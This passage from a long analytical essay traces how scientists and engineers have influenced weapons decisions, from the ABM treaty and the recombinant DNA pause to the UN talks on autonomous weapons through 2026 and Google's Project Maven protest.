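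This is unusually good evidence, but it has gaps. The State Department was recommending the same option, so Nixon might have chosen it without Meselson. Our account of Nixon's thinking comes from Kissinger, as Meselson remembered it in an interview more than fifty years later. In the same interview, Meselson says Reagan proposed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but Reagan was governor of California at the time. The argument that worked was a journalist's point about looking consistent, which Meselson said he would not normally have included because he thought of himself as a scientific and military adviser.

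### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the treaty of May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two sites against missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. They later cut this to one site. The limits were meant to keep either country from protecting its cities. If one side could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would build more to get through. In a crisis, the side with the defence might be tempted to strike first, hoping to shoot down whatever missiles the other had left to fire back.

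*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces this reasoning to a group of American economists, physicists and strategists who worked it out in the late 1950s in universities, on government panels and at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute. A 1960 issue of the journal *Daedalus* on arms control sold so well that its publishers brought out an enlarged edition, whose first printing of 20,000 copies sold out. Several members of the group took jobs under Kennedy. In Adler's account, the American government then chose their theory as the basis for negotiation, and the idea spread to the Soviet Union and finally into the treaty.

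The experts were defeated several times on the way. In 1967 the Johnson administration decided to build Sentinel, a light defence of the whole country with 17 sites. Two years later Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos. Scientists who had advised earlier presidents testified against Safeguard, but the Senate let it go ahead by a single vote. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about nine in ten of the scientists who usually spoke in public or advised on defence opposed it. But the experts were far from unanimous. When Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, both former senior government scientists, published an article arguing against missile defence, Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, called it "outrageous". Adler thinks the arms controllers were several factions with some common ground, and concludes that a community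 can be influential without being very coherent. Belfield reports that others have doubted whether AI experts are united enough on military questions to play a similar role.

Many people who had never read the theory also disliked missile defence. Residents of Boston, Chicago and Seattle did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and the Vietnam war was making Congress reluctant to pay for new weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims governments have in arms control talks (disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side) and describes Nixon's negotiators as pursuing a mixture of them. If so, the experts' theory of stability explains only part of the decision, even though, as the historian James Cameron observes, the 1972 agreements matched the ideas of Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop that theory.

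The United States did change its mind, though not quickly. It finished one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and Congress voted to close it almost at once. Nixon's next five successors kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

### Soviet scientists and their Western contacts

To produce a treaty, the argument had to persuade people on the Soviet side too. Some Soviet scientists heard it at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others. Vignard notes that many people think the manifesto itself had a limited effect on disarmament. The conferences were of more practical use. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defence would feed the arms race. A smaller group under the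 Harvard chemist Paul Doty, Meselson's friend, met Soviet colleagues regularly for about ten years from 1965.

The Soviet leaders took some convincing. When McNamara put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin was indignant that anyone should want to limit defensive weapons. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Adler lists other reasons why it signed: Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in the technology, wanted formal recognition as equals, hoped for better relations with the West and needed the money for the civilian economy.

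Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the fullest study of these contacts. He argues that their influence depended on how each country was governed. In the Soviet Union, scientists had few ways to reach the leadership, but a leader who accepted their advice could carry it out with little opposition. In the United States, almost anyone could find a sympathetic official or senator, including the scientists' opponents.

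His best example is nuclear testing in the 1980s. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to follow. Western doctors and scientists had urged a halt, and Soviet scientists, including the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, pressed Gorbachev to extend it. In 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site, although Moscow had resisted foreign monitors for decades. The Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, after eighteen months. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and look reasonable abroad, so he might have declared a halt without any scientists. He is much less likely to have let in the seismometers without them, since that required someone on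 each side who trusted the other.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most such research in the United States, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

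Researchers seem to have observed the pause, and the NIH created the committee within months. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, and that a few should wait. The NIH issued similar guidelines in June 1976. They applied to everyone it funded, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

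The NIH came closer than any other government body in these cases to doing what the insiders asked, but their request was also the easiest to grant. The biologists wanted their own funder to regulate them, using their own technical categories, and no general or minister opposed them. Critics have said that the organisers narrowed the agenda by leaving out biological warfare and the ethics of altering genes. When members of Congress proposed stricter laws in 1977, many of the same scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. From 1978 the NIH relaxed its rules as experience suggested that the dangers had been exaggerated. The guidelines, which did not cover companies that took no federal money, still exist.

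Outside pressure arguably kept the NIH strict at first. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents looked into them.

### Blinding lasers

Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs when some began to consider using them to blind people. Rosert and Sauer report that about thirty countries took an interest in military lasers. Diplomats had discussed blinding weapons in the 1970s but classed them as future weapons, which seemed less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland revived the idea of a ban in 1986.

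The ICRC took up the issue of blinding laser weapons in 1989. It avoided publicity and tried to persuade governments with expertise. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four expert meetings on the weapons' technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects, and the participants backed a ban. The medical evidence was especially important because defenders of the weapons often argued that blinding a soldier was kinder than killing him. Surgeons could not repair the damage or fit a replacement, and people take in most information about the world by sight. Few of these experts had built lasers, so the case is closer to the M85 study than to Berg's letter.

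The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, but led support for one after adopting its own policy of not using them. CCW members agreed on a protocol in October 1995, and that autumn the US Army cancelled a laser rifle it had been developing. Human Rights Watch had also been campaigning, and the end of the Cold War had made the weapon less urgent. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, but the protocol used the wording the Americans wanted. It covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and still allows armies to use lasers that blind people by accident.

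### How the cases score

| Case | Prominent and uncertain | Access | Data and norms fit | Early or technical stage | Credible and united | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck report and Szilard's petition, 1945 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | 1 |
| Missile-defence pledge, 1985–86 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | 1 |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | 5, for part of the request |
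| US biological weapons, 1969–70 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 5, until 2002 |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | 4, until 1987 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Blinding lasers, 1989–95 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

These scores are rough, and knowing the outcomes makes it tempting to score the winners generously. Still, access separates the cases better than anything else. Both failures lacked it, and the test ban, where Pauling had little and Eisenhower's advisers had plenty, fell in between. Prominence does not help at all. Missile defence was on the front pages in 1985, while Meselson described biological weapons in 1963 as a "slumbering topic". This supports Cross's doubts about uncertainty and suggests that a quiet issue can even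 be an advantage, since fewer officials have a position to defend.

The test ban doesn't fit the list well, because it lasted even though the scientists were divided and the weapon was old. The public and the missile crisis probably achieved what the experts could not. A bigger difficulty is that governments choose whom to listen to. Cross herself points out that the American government initially selected Adler's arms controllers, and in 1945 Stimson's committee selected Oppenheimer and his three colleagues. In such cases, the scientists' access may only show that officials already liked their advice.

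The strongest evidence for expert influence comes from cases where officials at first disagreed with the experts. Kissinger had recommended keeping some toxins, the United States had opposed a ban on blinding lasers, and Kosygin had scoffed at limits on missile defence.

### Do states listen only when the weapon is not worth much?

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the scientists were persuading governments already inclined to agree. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats a state's interest in arms control as a balance between a weapon's perceived military value and its perceived horribleness. On that view, experts mostly supply a respectable reason for giving up weapons that the armed forces hardly want.

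Several cases fit the idea that governments give up weapons or tests only when they can do without them. The US government ignored Franck and Szilard when it thought the bomb could end the war. Nuclear powers gave up testing in the atmosphere once they could test underground. The laser protocol did not ban any laser that armies were using. Nixon gave up biological and toxin weapons but kept a large chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon considered more important.

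Nixon's description of biological weapons as unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable was demonstrably false, according to the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1964 the Army and Navy ran twenty night-time trials over the Pacific, in which a jet sprayed bacteria upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. The weapons could have been used to attack whole cities.

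Biological weapons had little value to a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads, but they would have been worth much more to a country with none. Meselson's argument rested on that difference. Tucker thinks it plausible that Nixon belittled the weapons on purpose, to persuade other states that they were not worth having. The Soviet Union, which also had thousands of warheads, drew the opposite conclusion and secretly expanded its programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned it. Soviet biologists had raised the weapons' value in their leaders' eyes by helping to persuade them that genetic engineering would make better germs.

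Experts try to change how valuable officials think a system is. In the argument over missile defence, they spent ten years telling officials that interceptors would be easy to overwhelm and would provoke a larger Soviet arsenal. If officials came to think the system was worth little, the scientists were at least partly responsible, so the sceptic cannot treat that low opinion as a separate explanation.

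A fairer test is what the armed forces wanted before the decision. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins, supported missile defence, and resisted limits on testing. The American government, with its military's support, at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers. Meselson said the Chiefs disliked setting a precedent for giving up anything, so they may have cared less than their objections suggest. Still, presidents overruled them or made concessions to them, as when Kennedy promised the Chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests in return for their support.

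So the objection is too strong, though a weaker version holds. Scientists have helped governments to give up weapons that their generals would have preferred to keep, but in none of these cases did a leader give up a weapon he thought he needed to win or prevent a war. Persuading leaders to give up autonomous weapons looks difficult by that standard. Rosert and Sauer explain that supporters expect these weapons to be cheaper to operate, to work without a radio link that an enemy can jam, and to react faster than any human operator. A general who believes this will not want to be the only one without them.

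## Petitions to the United Nations against autonomous weapons

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without adopting a binding rule, despite three well-known letters from people who build AI. Scientists began to organise against these weapons when few armies had any. That early start should have helped them, since the ban on blinding lasers also came before armies had put the weapon into service.

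### The committee of 2009 and the first talks

In September 2009 four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. Only one of them, Noel Sharkey, worked on robots, though people often call it a roboticists' committee. Jürgen Altmann was a physicist, and Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow were philosophers. They wanted governments to discuss limits on armed robots and opposed letting machines decide on their own to use force. Rosert and Sauer write that the committee raised awareness among experts between 2010 and 2013, but that the issue gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch adopted it.

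*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, asked states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty, and asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in April 2013, with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control among its founding members. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, urged states to suspend work on the weapons until they had agreed on rules. That November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to hold their first meeting on autonomous weapons, which took place in May 2014.

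One appeal by insiders came before that decision. In October 2013 ICRAC published a call for a ban signed by 272 engineers, computer scientists and roboticists from 37 countries. Unlike the later letters, it came early enough that it could have helped start the talks, but it attracted far less notice. It probably made little difference by itself, because Heyns, Human Rights Watch and dozens of other organisations were already asking for much the same thing.

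Rosert and Sauer found that almost all governments agreed the UN took up the subject because of the campaign. Diplomats may say so partly out of courtesy to campaigners in the room, but the timing is consistent with their account. The scientists therefore helped to put autonomous weapons on the agenda mainly by joining a professionally run campaign.

The organisers of the 2014 meeting invited two roboticists to argue opposite sides, so delegates heard experts disagree. Sharkey wanted a ban, while Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology thought that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do.

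### The letters of 2015, 2017 and 2018

The organisers launched all three letters at the same annual AI conference. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised the first and third, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, the second.

| | July 2015 | August 2017 | July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, and tens of thousands of other people | 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries | About 2,400 people and more than 160 companies and organisations at the launch |
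| Addressed to | Governments and the public | Members of the CCW | Governments, and the signers themselves |
| Request | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" | That members "find a way to protect us all" from these weapons | Strong international norms and laws against lethal autonomous weapons |
| State of the CCW talks | Two informal meetings held | Expert group created, first meeting postponed | Expert group had met twice |

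The 2015 signers included Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They argued that if any major power pressed ahead with developing autonomous weapons, an arms race was almost inevitable. They also argued that the weapons would become cheap and reach the black market because they needed no rare materials, and that they would suit assassins and dictators. The signers compared themselves to chemists and biologists who had supported bans on weapons from their own fields.

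The researchers' argument differed from the campaign's, which relied heavily on the claim that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians. Better software could make that claim false, but it would strengthen the researchers' argument, because they feared a cheap weapon that reliably finds the right person.

The 2017 letter was much milder than many newspapers reported. They said Musk and the other founders had demanded a ban, but the founders did not use the word. They welcomed the CCW's decision to create an expert group and offered it technical advice. They also regretted that the group's first meeting, due to open that day, had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues.

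In 2018 the signers added a promise that they would neither take part in nor support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Such a promise could demonstrate commitment if keeping it required a sacrifice, but most of the signers gave up little. The big arms manufacturers did not sign, and most of the companies that did were not making such weapons.

### Whether the letters moved anyone

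The CCW talks began before any of the three letters. Russell spoke at the CCW's second meeting in April 2015, three months before the first letter, so the talks may have done more to prompt the letter than the letter did to advance the talks. In December 2016, after the first letter, the members formally replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, whose creation the founders welcomed the following August. In 2019, after the 2018 pledge, members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which mostly restate that existing law applies and that people remain responsible for what weapons do.

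The European Parliament cited all three letters in the preamble to a September 2018 resolution that urged EU governments to work towards negotiations on a binding treaty. But the Parliament does not control EU countries' defence policies, and in 2020 Austria was still the only EU country among the thirty that supported a ban at the CCW.

Letters to national governments may have achieved more. In November 2017 leading Canadian researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to support a ban. Two years later Trudeau instructed his foreign minister in writing to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. Belgian scientists wrote a similar letter in late 2017, and the Belgian parliament passed a resolution against the weapons the next summer. Both countries had supported the landmine ban early, so they were easy to persuade. Canada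 also went no further than stating its position. A few months after Trudeau's instructions, Rosert and Sauer described Canada as relatively quiet in Geneva.

The Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, who chaired the expert group in 2017, seems to have found the more dramatic warnings unhelpful. He told reporters after the group's first meeting that "the robots are not taking over the world".

The CCW would probably have created the expert group without the 2015 letter. Such a group is the convention's usual next step, and it had set one up on unexploded munitions in 2001 without any letter from engineers. For years, the convention's members also asked the new group only to discuss the subject and report back. The letters received extensive press coverage and gave sympathetic governments something to cite, but it is hard to name a decision in Geneva that would have gone differently without them.

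### Rosert and Sauer's comparison, six years on

In a 2020 study, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines, looking at how each had framed its issue, whom it had mobilised and where it had negotiated. They attributed the autonomous weapons campaign's problems to the weapon itself and the negotiating forum, and found little wrong with its mobilising. It had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, experienced lobbyists and the support of the usual gatekeepers.

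Autonomous weapons are not a clear category, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and its degree can change during a single mission. From the outside, an autonomous drone may look the same as one that a person is steering. A government that gives up autonomous weapons may therefore have to inspect software to identify them, which it would not need to do for landmines. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that there is still no agreement on what the term means.

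The campaign also had no victims to show. Mines take off legs and lasers destroy eyes, but an autonomous weapon leaves no characteristic injury. This problem has persisted since the weapons arrived, which the petitioners may not have expected. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish whether a drone had ever selected a person by itself. A campaigner with a photograph of a dead soldier usually cannot show whether a person or a machine chose him as a target.

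Their third finding, that no state had championed the cause, is now only partly true. Austria has sponsored resolutions in the UN General Assembly and hosted a large conference in Vienna in 2024. In October 2026 Ireland led a group of 50 states that asked for a strict negotiating mandate. The group included Brazil, Mexico, France, Germany and Italy, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. This is a real change from 2020, when the supporters were mostly from the Global South and had failed to form a coalition with Western states. But no government has yet invited the others to negotiate a treaty somewhere else, as Canada and Norway did.

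The consensus rule has not changed. Rosert and Sauer noted that the convention does not strictly require consensus, and proposed that campaigners lobby for majority voting inside the CCW. In November 2026, members instead wrote "by consensus" into the new mandate.

The two scholars also advised campaigners to stop asking for a ban on a type of weapon and to ask instead for a legal requirement of human control. The talks moved that way, which helped with the problem of defining the weapons but also gave opponents specific requirements to strike out.

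### The talks of 2023 to 2026

In 2023 CCW members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

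As support grew, the United States moved away from a treaty. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a senior diplomat who said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that the existing laws of war were enough, and Russia, India and Turkey backed that position. It formally asked at least six countries for support.

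The expert group finished its text in early September 2026. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a breakthrough. Three weeks later The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten the text during a closed final session of about fifteen hours. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) summarises the report, listing three things the diplomats removed: a requirement that systems work predictably and reliably, a reference to ethical considerations, and a rule that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as any other, and the smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

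Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the agenda on the first day of the November review conference in a dispute over the rights of observers. Ireland's group proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also wanted a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

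By Thursday evening opponents had put square brackets, the diplomats' mark for disputed wording, around every operative part of that plan. Løvold traces the concessions that followed. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", and then simply an instrument. At about two in the morning on Saturday the majority offered to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both the verb and the prohibitions, and an hour and a half later both had been removed.

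The 128 members therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that the work should settle which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can merely regulate. He had reason to defend the result, because the members had never before agreed to write an instrument of any kind on the subject. But they missed the 2026 deadline that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set for launching negotiations on an agreement. ABC News quoted Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, as complaining that states had agreed merely to talk "for the 14th year".

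### More than a third of states, and no cascade

The General Assembly decides by vote, so its records show how large the majority is. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The vote was 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported the most recent resolution. These resolutions have asked for reports, consultations and progress in Geneva, and a government can vote for them without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

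Finnemore and Sikkink hypothesize that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. The UN has 193 members, so reaching a third takes 65 states. Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons has that many supporters depends on what counts as support.

| Date | States | Share of UN members | What they backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | 16% | A ban |
| September 2025 | 42 | 22% | Negotiations based on the chair's text |
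| September 2026 | More than 70 | About 37% | Negotiations based on the chair's text |
| October 2026 | 50 | 26% | A strict mandate with a timetable |
| November 2026 | 98 | 51% | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |
| Latest Assembly vote | 163 | 84% | A resolution on the subject |

The shares are approximate because the counts may include Palestine and the Holy See, which are parties to the CCW but not full members of the UN.

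Support is 33 states above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold for a norm cascade by Stop Killer Robots' count, the most generous relevant one, but 15 below it by the strictest recent count. The threshold is a minimum, so reaching it does not guarantee a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink also required the support of critical states, and support among them is mixed. France, Germany and Italy, which all have large arms industries, asked for a strict mandate, but Britain did not join them. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding instrument, and India and Turkey sided with the United States in September.

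The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. Russia opposed all three.

A simpler reason no cascade has begun is that governments have no treaty on autonomous weapons to join. Support for the landmine ban surged when Canada set a date for signing a treaty. A government that is open to negotiating on autonomous weapons can hold that position indefinitely, since nobody is asking it to sign.

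Social pressure is also weak when several states resist together. A government that rejects a norm loses standing if it looks isolated, but the United States does not look isolated when it shares a position with India, Israel and Turkey. These governments also have much more at stake than reputation. By 1997 few generals strongly defended landmines, whereas armies in several current wars are trying to get autonomous drones into service as fast as they can.

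### What armies did in the meantime

The Defense Department issued the main American rule on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* was published. Some readers have taken the directive as a response to the report, but officials had been working on it long before the report came out, so the report cannot have been the cause.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. In January 2023 the Biden administration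 issued a new version that kept the phrase about human judgment, added the department's ethical principles for AI, and set up a working group to advise on reviews.

As a national rule, the directive reached the third level, a commitment, but the government can rewrite it on its own. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, and by late September no new version had appeared. The directive's 2023 text called for human judgment when officials test and verify these systems. American diplomats were removing safeguards from the UN text similar to some still in the department's directive.

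The Defense Department is also reorganising itself around autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later its planners received a list of near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command brings budgets, careers and officers whose job is to defend it, so campaigners who found it hard to argue against an experimental programme will find it harder to argue against a command.

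Russia's position has hardly changed. According to Jurist, Russia told the 2026 conference that existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and cited its own earlier paper on the need to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

China's position is less favourable to a ban than it sounds. In April 2018 it said that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In later working papers, it counted a weapon as unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts without human involvement at any stage, cannot be switched off, strikes indiscriminately, and learns to exceed what people expected of it. No military would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban on these terms and continue everything it is building. It abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2023.

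Weapons with some autonomy are now common in wars, though machines that choose their own targets are much rarer. In Ukraine, both sides use drones that steer themselves over the last stretch after an operator points them at a target, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. Le Poidevin also mentions Sudan and the Middle East. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few instances, but not widely. The Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, has worked this way for decades.

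AI also helps people choose targets. According to the Washington Post report, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. People still order the strikes, so the weapons are not autonomous, but a person who approves a thousand suggestions in a day cannot give each one much thought. The deleted rule on checking targets would have applied to this practice.

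Bode and Huelss warned that armies might set standards for autonomous weapons by habit while diplomats were still talking. The evidence so far supports them. The researchers' letters to the United Nations have had no visible effect on what the main military powers build.

### Leaving Geneva or staying

Løvold thinks that states that want binding rules must now look outside the CCW. They have at least two models. One government could invite willing states to a separate conference, as Canada and Norway each did. Or the General Assembly could take over, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority within a week.

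In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the UN talks because the supporters were too few and had no leader. The number of supporters no longer justifies that advice. Only about forty states wanted a complete landmine ban when Canada took the lead, and 25 had backed the cluster munitions declaration when Norway did.

Their other reason still holds. They pointed out that before the landmine talks moved, the governments concerned had already agreed that they wanted a total ban. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons agree that there should be negotiations, but some want to prohibit whole classes of weapon, while others would settle for writing down how existing law applies. They might spend the first year of a new conference arguing over the definition that delegates in Geneva have debated since 2014.

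Supporters of keeping the talks in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can also argue that a treaty without the great powers would achieve less for autonomous weapons than it did for landmines. A country that gives up landmines protects its own farmers whatever its neighbours do, but one that gives up autonomous weapons gains much less unless its enemies do the same, and it may lose the next war. Ukraine could hardly join a ban that Russia had rejected. The CCW is the one forum where the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all discuss these weapons.

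These states have been in the talks for more than a decade, however, and the new mandate lets any one of them block the result in 2028. By then autonomous weapons will be much more common. A separate treaty that these states did not join could still close markets to exporters, discourage smaller armies that have not yet bought such weapons, and make governments that use them explain themselves.

The most promising ban would be narrow. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can predict, and regulate the rest. A ban on weapons that target people is easy to explain, and it would still allow the missile defences that navies will not give up. It would also give technologists more useful work than signing letters. Defenders of these weapons say that they are accurate and predictable, much as the maker of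 the M85 said that its bomblets were reliable. Engineers could test the defenders' claim by examining captured drones and take the results to the negotiators.

Governments could attend the expert group's sessions in 2027 and 2028 while a smaller number of them draft a treaty elsewhere. The threat of an outside treaty might make the opponents in Geneva more flexible. The plan depends on one of the fifty governments in Ireland's group being willing to send out invitations to the treaty talks, which would annoy Washington.

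## Refusing to build: employee protest and military contracts

Engineers who oppose a weapon can refuse to build it, as well as write to the United Nations. Such a refusal usually begins when staff who are hard to replace threaten to leave or stop work. If their managers take the threat seriously, the company gives up the project and the government loses a supplier. The government can then change what it wants, find another supplier or punish the company. The Pentagon found other suppliers after Google gave up a military contract in 2018 and after Anthropic refused its terms in 2026. It also tried to punish Anthropic.

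### What gives employees power over a company

Belfield explains the early part of this process with research on labour disputes. Each side in a negotiation is strong if it can harm the other by refusing to agree and can withstand the harm to itself while the deadlock lasts. Drawing on the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, he lists five things that affect workers' strength: what the company sells, how bargaining is organised, how much the work depends on skill, how many replacements are available, and how willing the workers are to act together.

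He thought AI staff in 2020 did well on all of these except the organisation of bargaining, since few technology workers belonged to a union. As evidence that AI staff would act, he cited a British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. The survey was small, and people who have resigned on principle are probably more eager to say so.

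All five conditions concern the company, so they help predict whether engineers will win an argument with their managers, but not what the government will do afterwards. That depends on how many other companies can do the work and how long it takes to switch, and the engineers at one company control neither.

### Google and Project Maven

In April 2018, Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the company's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, and to promise that it would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned over the contract.

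Google had little money at stake in the first contract, which press reports valued at about $9 million. That would have paid 18 to 30 AI specialists for a year at the salaries Belfield quotes, and Google's parent company took in about $137 billion in 2018. Managers hoped the work would grow much larger, but a few dozen more resignations could have cost Google more than the contract was then worth. Belfield's analysis fits this case well, because the staff could do Google more harm than the Pentagon could.

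Google announced in June that it would let the contract lapse the following March, and a week later it published a set of AI principles. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The staff had therefore won part of the policy they wanted and the cancellation, though not immediately. That October, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. The missing certifications would have been reason enough to withdraw, so the decision is weak evidence of how strong the principles were.

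The Pentagon kept Maven going without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest may have delayed the programme, but any delay is hard to see in what the armed forces later bought.

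The Pentagon's one response was to adopt five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, which an advisory board chaired by Google's former chairman, Eric Schmidt, had drafted. Belfield had expected AI staff and the Pentagon to stay at odds, but said this process might bring them closer. It probably did, by making military work easier for engineers to accept, but it gave the Google staff nothing they had asked for.

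Google gradually returned to military work. In December 2022, it was one of four companies that won shares in a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025, it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Belfield's paper opens with Hassabis's 2019 advice to researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were scarce.

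Google's staff tried again in April 2026, when several hundred of them asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway.

### The boycott of KAIST

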